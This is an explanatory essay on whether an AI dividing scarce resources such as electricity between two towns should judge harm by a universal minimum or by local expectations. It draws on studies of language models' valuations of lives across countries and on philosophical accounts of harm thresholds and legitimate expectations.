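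The first author pointed out that the experiment concerned terminal illness, which people have everywhere, so the malaria example doesn't apply directly. But it does show how a local baseline can enter a question that seems to be only about lives. A model that judges news against what is normal in each country resembles an AI that measures Northside's power against a baseline of 24 hours and Southside's against 6. The rerun does not prove that local baselines caused GPT-4o's unequal rates. The first author also reported that the rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, which suggests that the original figures reflect quick reactions more than considered judgements.

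Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested another feature of the method by letting the model decline to rank the countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from each pair of the same 11 countries, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle point for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, the model again favoured some countries over others.

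This is good evidence that GPT-4o treats the countries equally when the question allows it. But it does not fully explain the original rates. An indifferent model forced to choose might break ties consistently, but a ten-to-one rate means choosing one Japanese life over several American ones, which is more than breaking a tie. "No preference" could also be an answer the model learned to give to sensitive questions, as Mazeika and colleagues' remark about outright denials suggests. An AI that has to ration medicine or electricity won't always have a neutral option, so its forced choices still matter.

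### The same question in another setting

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to write a news article or school essay that takes a position on foreign aid than to ask it how many lives in one country equal one in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices depend on the task. They had five models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, which included deaths prevented in seven world regions, sums of money and animals saved. Each model made the choices with no stated task, and then while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script.

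The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and outcomes involving human life were among the least stable. Qwen3's rankings of those outcomes had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most.

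Across all kinds of outcomes, not only lives, the exchange rate for the median pair was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When Trhlik and colleagues looked at how much money the models treated as equal to a human life, the highest amount was typically 1.89 times the lowest.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. This requires a zero point, and they used "no change". Suppose preventing a death scores 3 and receiving $1 million scores 2, so preventing the death counts 1.5 times as much. If the zero point were one unit lower, the scores would be 4 and 3 and the ratio would be 1.33, although the model would make the same choices. A ratio also becomes very large when the second outcome scores close to zero. This may account for some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded twentyfold for a tenth of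 the pairs, but it matters less for the median.

Asking a model a question without giving it a task does not reveal its underlying values. In a separate test, the five models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. Compared with its own average, each model leaned more towards rich countries when it had no stated task and more towards poorer ones when it was writing a video script. A researcher who tested the models only without a task would have overestimated how much they generally favour rich countries.

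*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that models' moral judgements also vary with the language of the prompt and do not consistently match the values of that language's speakers. A model could therefore give Northside and Southside different advice because they speak different languages, without following either town's standards.

Telling a model whose perspective to take does not reliably make it answer from that perspective. Khan and colleagues told models to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would, then measured how far the answers were from those of real people. With a simple instruction, the average distance was 6.1 times the distance between people in different countries. With instructions that software had optimised for the task, it was still 1.9 times. Asking people in another country would have been a better way to learn what Nigerians thought than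 asking a model to answer as a Nigerian. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but naming the place may not be enough for a developer who wants a local baseline.

### Do these preferences affect what models do?

An unequal exchange rate would matter less if it appeared only in questionnaires. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. They first used the same kind of forced choice to find how seven models ranked outcomes, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of the choices set aside for checking. They then asked each model to enter a writing or translation competition and told it that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

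A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to try hard improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better work.

This result counts against the idea that models secretly work towards saving some nationalities over others, but it is less reassuring about an AI that allocates resources. The competition tested whether a preference would change how well a model did an unrelated job, whereas the AI in the two towns has the job of choosing between people. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did follow their stated preferences. Giving such advice is much closer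 to deciding which town should get power.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), each of 20 models assigned a series of maths problems and factual questions to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. A recipient's "welfare" was the number of tasks it received. Giving most of the tasks to the best recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out was more equal. The study measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so 1 means that every recipient got the same number of tasks.

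| Allocator | Equality | Correct answers relative to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.45 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5-High (least equal model) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Simple rule favouring equality | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Simple rule favouring efficiency | 0.25 | 122.2 |

All 20 models divided the tasks less equally than random choice did. The present division of electricity between Northside and Southside, in which one town has four times as much as the other, would score 0.70 on the same measure, which is more equal than any model's division. Yet the models were also far less efficient than the simple rule that favoured efficiency. When Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by efficiency to get an overall score, random choice beat 15 of the 20 models.

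Most of the models favoured output over equality. Shi and colleagues describe them as strongly utilitarian, but the label is misleading because maximising output is different from maximising welfare. If welfare is the number of tasks a recipient gets, each task adds one unit whoever receives it, so a utilitarian would have no reason to favour the most capable recipients. Total welfare would even rise when a recipient failed, because the allocator then assigned the task again. An AI with the same tendency might send electricity to whichever town's factories used it most productively, even if the other town's households needed it more.

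The recipients also started with nothing and had no expectations, so the experiment can't show whether models would protect an advantage that someone was used to. It does show that the models' priorities are easy to shift when they allocate resources. Limiting the length of their answers made the allocations less equal, while threats and temptations in the prompt made them more equal.

### Do people in different places see different harms?

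Developers often teach models what counts as harmful using people's ratings, so differences among raters could lead to different baselines. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests someone might make to an AI. The scale ran from 0 (such as a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (such as a request for help with trafficking children). The researchers chose many borderline requests to bring out disagreement.

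The content of a request affected its rating much more than the rater's traits did. Features such as a threat of physical danger or harm to children explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. People disagreed a good deal, but their age, education or politics did little to predict their answers. A model that guessed a person's standard of harm from their demographic group would therefore often be wrong. The study doesn't show how much standards differ between countries, because country was not among the ten demographic traits it recorded.

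One of its results is a problem for local baselines. People who had seen more abuse online rated requests as more harmful, whereas they should have rated them as less harmful if people judged harm by what they were used to. They may have known better what such requests can lead to. Familiarity with a harm can make people more alert to it, so a designer who assumed that it always makes them less sensitive would wrongly expect lower ratings from these raters.

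Region matters more when the harm depends on a local meaning. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for image generators that describe scenes most people would find ordinary but that are offensive or threatening in one of six regions. A scene might include a gesture that is an insult in only one of them. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 10, once with no cultural information and once in the role of an anthropologist from the relevant region, with a summary of its history and social norms. The average score rose from 6.92 to 7.74 with the cultural information. For prompts that would be harmful anywhere, the two scores were almost identical.

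The East Asian anthropologist gave East Asian prompts an average score of 7.45 with no summary, 7.67 with the correct summary and 7.16 with a summary about Europe. Telling the model to look harder for hidden meanings therefore does not explain the difference.

A judge without cultural information can also overestimate harm. Jang and colleagues rescored an older set of prompts. On the health advice prompts, the judge with no assigned culture gave an average score of 6.8, compared with 3.2 for both the North American and South Asian roles.

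These scores come from simulated perspectives, not from people in each region. Native speakers confirmed that every culture-specific prompt was harmful in its setting but did not supply the scores, and Khan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt how well a model can stand in for a population. The six regions also leave out Africa, where evidence is most needed for comparing rich and poor populations.

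Even if the simulated scores are accurate, they don't support judging each region by a lower or higher standard. An insulting gesture is harmful because it insults people. A single rule against insults would cover it everywhere, but a model needs local knowledge of what the gesture means to apply that rule correctly. An AI might likewise need information that Southside's households cook with electricity and Northside's with gas to identify which cut would leave people without a hot meal. That information would concern the cut's effect on people, whatever level of supply they were used to.

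### Looking for a single baseline

Models give stable answers when the outcomes are very different. They consistently rank saving a life above receiving money, whatever the setting, which makes it plausible that a model has one baseline that these tests measure badly. But disputes over a baseline usually concern smaller differences, such as whether two lost hours matter more in one town than in another, and the models' judgements about these changed most easily. Mistral Large 3 stopped distinguishing between countries when the wording changed, and GPT-4o's preference for Japanese over American lives shrank once the prompt specified who would die.

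The direction of the inequality also varies. In one study, models accepted less money for an African's time, but in another, GPT-4o valued a Nigerian life more than an American one. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and measured different things. They do rule out simple descriptions such as "language models undervalue the poor" or "language models favour the poor". The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that current models apply no single stable baseline across populations.

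This makes it easy to mislead people about a model's values, even by accident. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their tests in advance, so that nobody can try several wordings and publish only the most striking result. Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting the setting along with any claim about what a model prefers. Similarly, if the AI ranked the two towns fairly in a questionnaire, the grid's operator would learn little about how it would respond to an engineer's urgent message at night. If the operator wants an 8-hour minimum for both towns, it will have to write that into the AI's instructions and test them with the kinds of messages the AI will receive.

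## Can an AI combine a universal minimum with local expectations?

An AI could try to use both a common minimum and local expectations, since using only the minimum would mean ignoring every loss above it, and using only local expectations would mean ignoring any deprivation that people are used to. Suppose the common minimum is 12 hours of electricity a day, and the AI can take 6 of a Northside household's 24 hours to raise a Southside household from 6 hours to 12. The common minimum favours this transfer but local expectations count against it, so anyone who combines the two has to decide which matters more when they conflict.

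### Hybrid accounts of harm

Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates two questions: whether a person is in a harmed state, and whether somebody harmed them. She answers only the first. On her general formula, a person with welfare W suffers harm if and only if

W < T or W < C,

where T is a fixed threshold and C is a level for comparison. Each half covers cases that the other misses. The comparison covers people who lose something but are still well off, and the threshold covers people who have always been badly off, such as a patient born with a painful condition. In the two towns, the fixed threshold covers Southside's 6 hours and the comparison covers Northside's loss.

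In the version Unruh defends, C is the person's earlier level of well-being and T is the point at which someone is faring neither well nor badly. A designer who sets T at 12 hours is therefore using her formula with a different threshold. Her version does not count a missed benefit as a harm. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, he is in a harmed state because he is in pain, but he is not in one if she stops him from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. By the same reasoning, blocking a new power line would leave Southside in a harmed state, but blocking a spare line to Northside would harm nobody there.

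The two halves can also give conflicting results for one person. When a fairy's potion dulls Cinderella's toothache without curing it, Unruh holds that Cinderella is both harmed, because she is still in pain, and benefited, because the pain is less. A Southside household that went from 6 hours to 9 would be in the same position. Unruh's account describes such cases well but gives no overall verdict.

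Unruh warns against adding the two kinds of harm to reach a verdict. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Adding Ann's loss (−10) to her current welfare (5) gives −5, which makes her appear as badly off as Bob. The same mistake would make the AI indifferent to the transfer between the towns, because without it Southside is 6 hours short of the minimum, and with it Northside is 6 hours short of what it had. Unruh is right that these are different kinds of harm, but an AI that may not add them needs another way to choose between them.

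Lukas Meyer's *disjunctive* view, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, concerns acts rather than states. An act can harm someone by leaving them either below a threshold or worse off than if the agent had not interacted with them. Meyer needs the threshold for future people who would never have existed without the policy that damaged their world, since they cannot say it left them worse off. He needs the comparison for losses that leave the victim above the threshold, such as the theft of a rich man's new convertible.

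Meyer suggests that the objection to the act is presumably stronger if both conditions hold. Cutting a Southside household from 12 hours to 6 would meet both, while cutting a Northside household from 24 to 18 would meet only one. But his threshold condition applies only if the person would not have been below the threshold without the agent. If a new AI operator inherits Southside's 6 hours and changes nothing, neither condition seems to hold. Meyer's view would then support an objection to the transfer but not to leaving Southside as it is.

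Unruh also objects with the case of a careful lorry driver who cannot avoid hitting a child who runs into the road, where a second lorry would have hit the child anyway. The threshold condition is not met because the driver did all he could to minimise the harm, and the comparative condition is not met because the child would have fared no better without him. Yet he surely harmed the child, even if nobody should blame him.

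### A floor-first rule

A designer could settle the conflict by ranking the baselines. On a *floor-first rule*, harms below a common minimum take priority, and above it the AI judges losses by local expectations. Let F be the floor, h the hours a household gets and e the hours it expects. Then

shortfall = max(0, F − h),

loss above the floor = max(0, e − max(h, F)).

Under a floor-first rule, the AI picks the option with the smallest total shortfall below the floor and considers losses above the floor only to break ties. *Thresholds, Critical Levels, and Generalized Sufficientarian Principles* likewise starts from an axiom giving absolute priority to people below a threshold. Unlike a pure sufficiency rule, the floor-first rule also uses local expectations.

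The table applies the rule to one household from each town, with F at 12.

| Hours moved | Northside and Southside | Shortfall | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 and 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 and 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 18 and 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 15 and 15 | 0 | 9 |

The AI moves 6 hours rather than 9, because the last three would disappoint Northside without reducing any shortfall. Southside's low expectations don't affect the answer, which would be the same if its households expected only 3 hours. The rule also cannot produce a circular ranking while the floor and the expectations stay fixed, because each option keeps the same two numbers whatever the AI compares it with.

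If expectations change with supply, Northside's protection can erode. Once its households are used to 18 hours, the AI will no longer count the 6 hours they lost. But repeated cuts cannot take either town below 12 hours as long as there is enough power for both, so the floor limits the decline that a purely local baseline allows.

### Problems with the floor

The result depends heavily on where the designer sets the floor. With a floor of 8 hours, the rule would leave the households with 22 and 8 hours of power, and with a floor of 15 it would divide the power equally. With a floor of 20, the 30 available hours are too few to bring both households up to it. Every division that gives each household at least 10 hours has a total shortfall of 10, so the rule ranks all these divisions equally. With a floor of 24, the present division also ties with all the more equal ones, so a very generous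 floor can do as little for Southside as a very low one.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) describes the philosophical literature as "almost silent" on how to select a threshold. One proposal it mentions, by Hassoun, is to ask what a reasonable, free and caring person would consider necessary for a minimally good life. For electricity, that person could list uses, such as running a water pump or reading after dark, and work out how many hours of power they require. This is more informative than picking a round number, though people would still disagree about which uses to include.

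Absolute priority also has extreme results. Suppose one Southside household is still below the 12-hour floor and, because of a bad line, the AI could give it an extra minute a day only by taking 12 hours from each of Northside's 1,000 households. The rule would require the AI to do so, since nobody in Northside would fall below the floor.

The designer could instead count each hour of shortfall as, say, 10 hours of loss above the floor. The AI would still make the original transfer, because 60 outweighs 6, but it would refuse to cut Northside's power for half the day to gain one minute of power in Southside. With a fixed weight, though, many small losses can add up to outweigh a severe shortfall. Suppose restoring power to a household with none meant switching off all 1,000 Northside households for 8 minutes a day. The household's shortfall of 12 hours would count as 120, and Northside's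 losses would total about 133 hours, so the AI would leave the household without power. A designer who finds both results unacceptable could give absolute priority to shortfalls below a lower, emergency floor and apply a weight to those between that floor and the main one.

The rule also gives a household with 11 hours and 59 minutes absolute priority over one with 12 hours, though their lives are practically the same. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) describes a view that avoids this jump because the extra priority shrinks to zero as people approach the threshold. For example, an hour could have a weight of 2.5 for a household with 6 hours, falling steadily to 1 for a household with 12. The six hours that Southside gains would then count for 10.5, still more than the 6 that Northside loses.

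This gradual version protects Southside less securely. If the AI also applied a loss weight of 2, each hour taken from Northside would count for 2. An hour given to Southside counts for more than 2 only until the household there has 8 hours, so the AI would stop transferring hours when Northside had 22 and Southside had 8. A designer who uses the gradual version should therefore not give losses extra weight in comparisons with people below the floor.

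### Which expectations deserve protection?

The floor-first rule seems too broad because it protects whatever people expect. A Northside household might expect 24 hours because the operator promised it, or only because its residents think people like them should come first. Philosophers and lawyers call an expectation *legitimate* if others have a reason to respect it.

The political philosopher Alexander Brown argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* that people's expectations about a public agency are legitimate if and only if the agency was responsible for creating them after taking on the job of deciding the matter. He rejects accounts that require a basis in law, a just society or a legitimate authority.

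How the agency created the expectation affects what it owes. If it merely let people enjoy a benefit for years, they can expect a fair procedure before it changes course, but not the benefit itself. They can expect the benefit if the agency promised it, or if it knew a change was coming and failed to warn them. In one of Brown's examples, an English council knew for about a year that a woman was using public money to employ her son as a carer, against its normal policy. It then gave her four weeks' notice that the payments would stop. The ombudsman found that she and her son had a legitimate expectation, which Brown attributes to the council's failure to warn them.

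Decades of reliable power would therefore entitle Northside to be consulted, but not to keep its 24 hours. It would have a stronger claim if the operator had planned the cut for a year and said nothing while families bought electric boilers. If the operator had promised Southside 12 hours, Southside too would have a claim under this account, in addition to its claim under the common minimum. Brown adds that other considerations, such as the public interest, can outweigh any of these claims.

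Brown does not require an expectation to be just. Quigley (2023), in *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, objects that Brown's account therefore seems to give some weight even to the expectations of slaveowners in the American South, which Quigley would give none. He thinks an expectation is legitimate if people did nothing wrong in forming it or in building their lives around it, so even a moderately unjust expectation can be legitimate. His main example is American homeowners who oppose new apartment buildings. The state encouraged them to plan around one place for decades, for instance by supporting 30-year mortgages. He therefore thinks their expectations have some weight, though not enough to hold up reform, and suggests that compensation could recognise their claim without giving them a veto.

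Northside's families resemble those homeowners if they moved there in good faith and never knew how little power Southside had. They also resemble the many people who expect to keep emitting more carbon than a just per-person share, as Meyer and Sanklecha (2011) point out. Quigley reports that Meyer and Sanklecha later proposed protecting only expectations within the range that a fair procedure might have allowed. If that range were 12 to 18 hours, Northside could legitimately expect 18 but not 24. Quigley replies that in a very unjust society hardly anyone's expectations would qualify.

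Lazou (2023), in *Do Promises Towards Fossil Fuel Owners Matter?*, takes a stricter view of promises. A criminal who promises an accomplice a share of the takings from a bank robbery gives him no claim to the money, because she had no right to rob the bank. But if he reasonably relied on her promise when he booked a holiday, she may owe him the cancellation fee. Lazou concludes that owners of fossil fuels that must stay in the ground may be owed what they invested because of false expectations, but not the profits they hoped for.

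Critics such as Fergus Green and Matt Matravers argue that if only just expectations count, expectations add nothing, since justice already determines what people should get. Lazou answers that justice often permits several outcomes, and a promise can be a reason to choose one of them. This fits the floor-first rule well. If the operator had no right to promise Northside 24 hours while Southside lacked a decent minimum, Northside's families could claim the cost of their boilers but not the hours. Above the floor, giving Northside 18 hours and Southside 12 might be as just as giving them 16 and 14, and a promise of 18 hours to Northside would then be a good reason to choose the first split.

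People also need time to adjust. Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, finds existing theories of legitimate expectations inadequate and argues that governments should make sure people have the time and ability to adapt to new laws. But a delay can do a lot of harm to other people. If the AI moved one hour of daily power at the start of each month for six months, a Southside household would be 5 hours short of the minimum each day in the first month, 4 in the second, and so on, for a total shortfall of 450 hours with 30-day months. A strict floor-first rule would not permit the delay just to soften Northside's disappointment, though it might if a sudden cut would endanger people who rely on medical devices. It would be better to warn Northside before the extra power can reach Southside.

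### Does the right baseline depend on the AI's role?

An AI that advises one person has a different job from one that divides power between two towns. Suppose a Southside shopkeeper asks a chatbot whether to buy a freezer. The answer should depend on when the power usually fails, what a generator costs nearby and whether customers pay extra for cold drinks. The chatbot can't change the 6-hour supply, so its advice should take that limit as given. Advice that assumed a 12-hour supply because everyone ought to have one could ruin the shopkeeper.

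The operator's AI sets the supply, so it cannot treat Southside's 6 hours as a fixed condition. It also needs a common scale to compare one town's loss with the other's gain. Brown's account gives a further reason to hold it to a higher standard, since people have little choice but to rely on whoever makes binding decisions about their interests. In the notes to his encyclopedia entry, Meyer suggests that taking on a role with duties to help others, such as a lifeguard's, already counts as interacting with the people it protects. On that reading, an AI that accepts the job of running the grid cannot excuse Southside's shortage by saying that it kept the old schedule.

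An AI that advises individuals can also influence how resources are allocated. If the same chatbot advised every household in Southside not to apply for more hours of electricity because applications usually fail, the power company would see little demand and might send the power elsewhere. The advice could be sensible for each household and still reduce the town's supply. A developer whose system advises a large share of a population should therefore check the combined effect of its advice against a common standard.

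Even an allocator needs local information, but it should avoid a local standard for how much deprivation counts as harm. Suppose the common standard requires every clinic to keep its vaccines cold. If Southside's clinic has an insulated refrigerator that needs 8 hours of power a day and Northside's has an ordinary one that needs 20, the AI should give Northside more hours so that both clinics meet the standard. It would be applying a local standard if it reasoned that spoiled vaccines matter less in Southside because people there are used to them.

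A designer can test whether an AI is applying a local standard or just considering local facts by changing only what people expect. The designer could describe two clinics with the same refrigerators, weather and patients, but say that shortages are normal where one of them is. If the AI treats a power cut at that clinic as less serious, it is using a local standard. A clinic used to shortages may have bought a generator, so the test would have to account for such precautions, which are also local facts.

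Some harms do depend on local standards. Custom determines whether a small tip insults a waiter, but not whether the waiter can afford food.

### Can the people affected choose the floor?

Letting residents set the minimum would address the complaint that outsiders impose it. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* describes Timmer's "political sufficientarianism", in which people choose the threshold through fair democratic procedures. Residents also know things a distant designer may not, such as which hours of the evening matter most.

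One objection to setting the floor by vote is that adapted expectations still affect it. Suppose each of the 2,000 households proposes a floor and the AI adopts the median. Southside's households, who have stopped hoping for much, all propose 8 hours. Northside's all propose 6, because any hours above that would be taken from them. The median is halfway between, at 7. If Southside's households had proposed 12, it would have been 9. Southside's low expectations therefore lower the floor by two hours, and Northside's self-interest lowers it further.

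The experiments with a veil of ignorance suggest that hiding from voters which town they will live in would reduce the effect of self-interest. It would do less to correct for adaptation, since someone who sincerely believes that 8 hours is plenty may still believe it behind the veil. The operator could instead ask residents to vote on what everyone's supply should make possible, such as refrigerating medicine or studying after dark, and engineers could calculate the hours needed. People who no longer hope for 12 hours may still think that every child should be able to study in the evening.

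This would not fully remove the problem, because people can also come to accept that certain activities are not for them. The operator could set a lower limit on health grounds and let residents vote only on whether to go above it, but then someone other than the voters would have chosen part of the floor. Some outside standard seems unavoidable anyway, because Timmer's procedure has to be fair, and an online vote held in the evening would not be fair if half the voters had no electricity. The operator could also supply a provisional minimum of 12 hours for a year before the vote, so that both towns would know what they were choosing.
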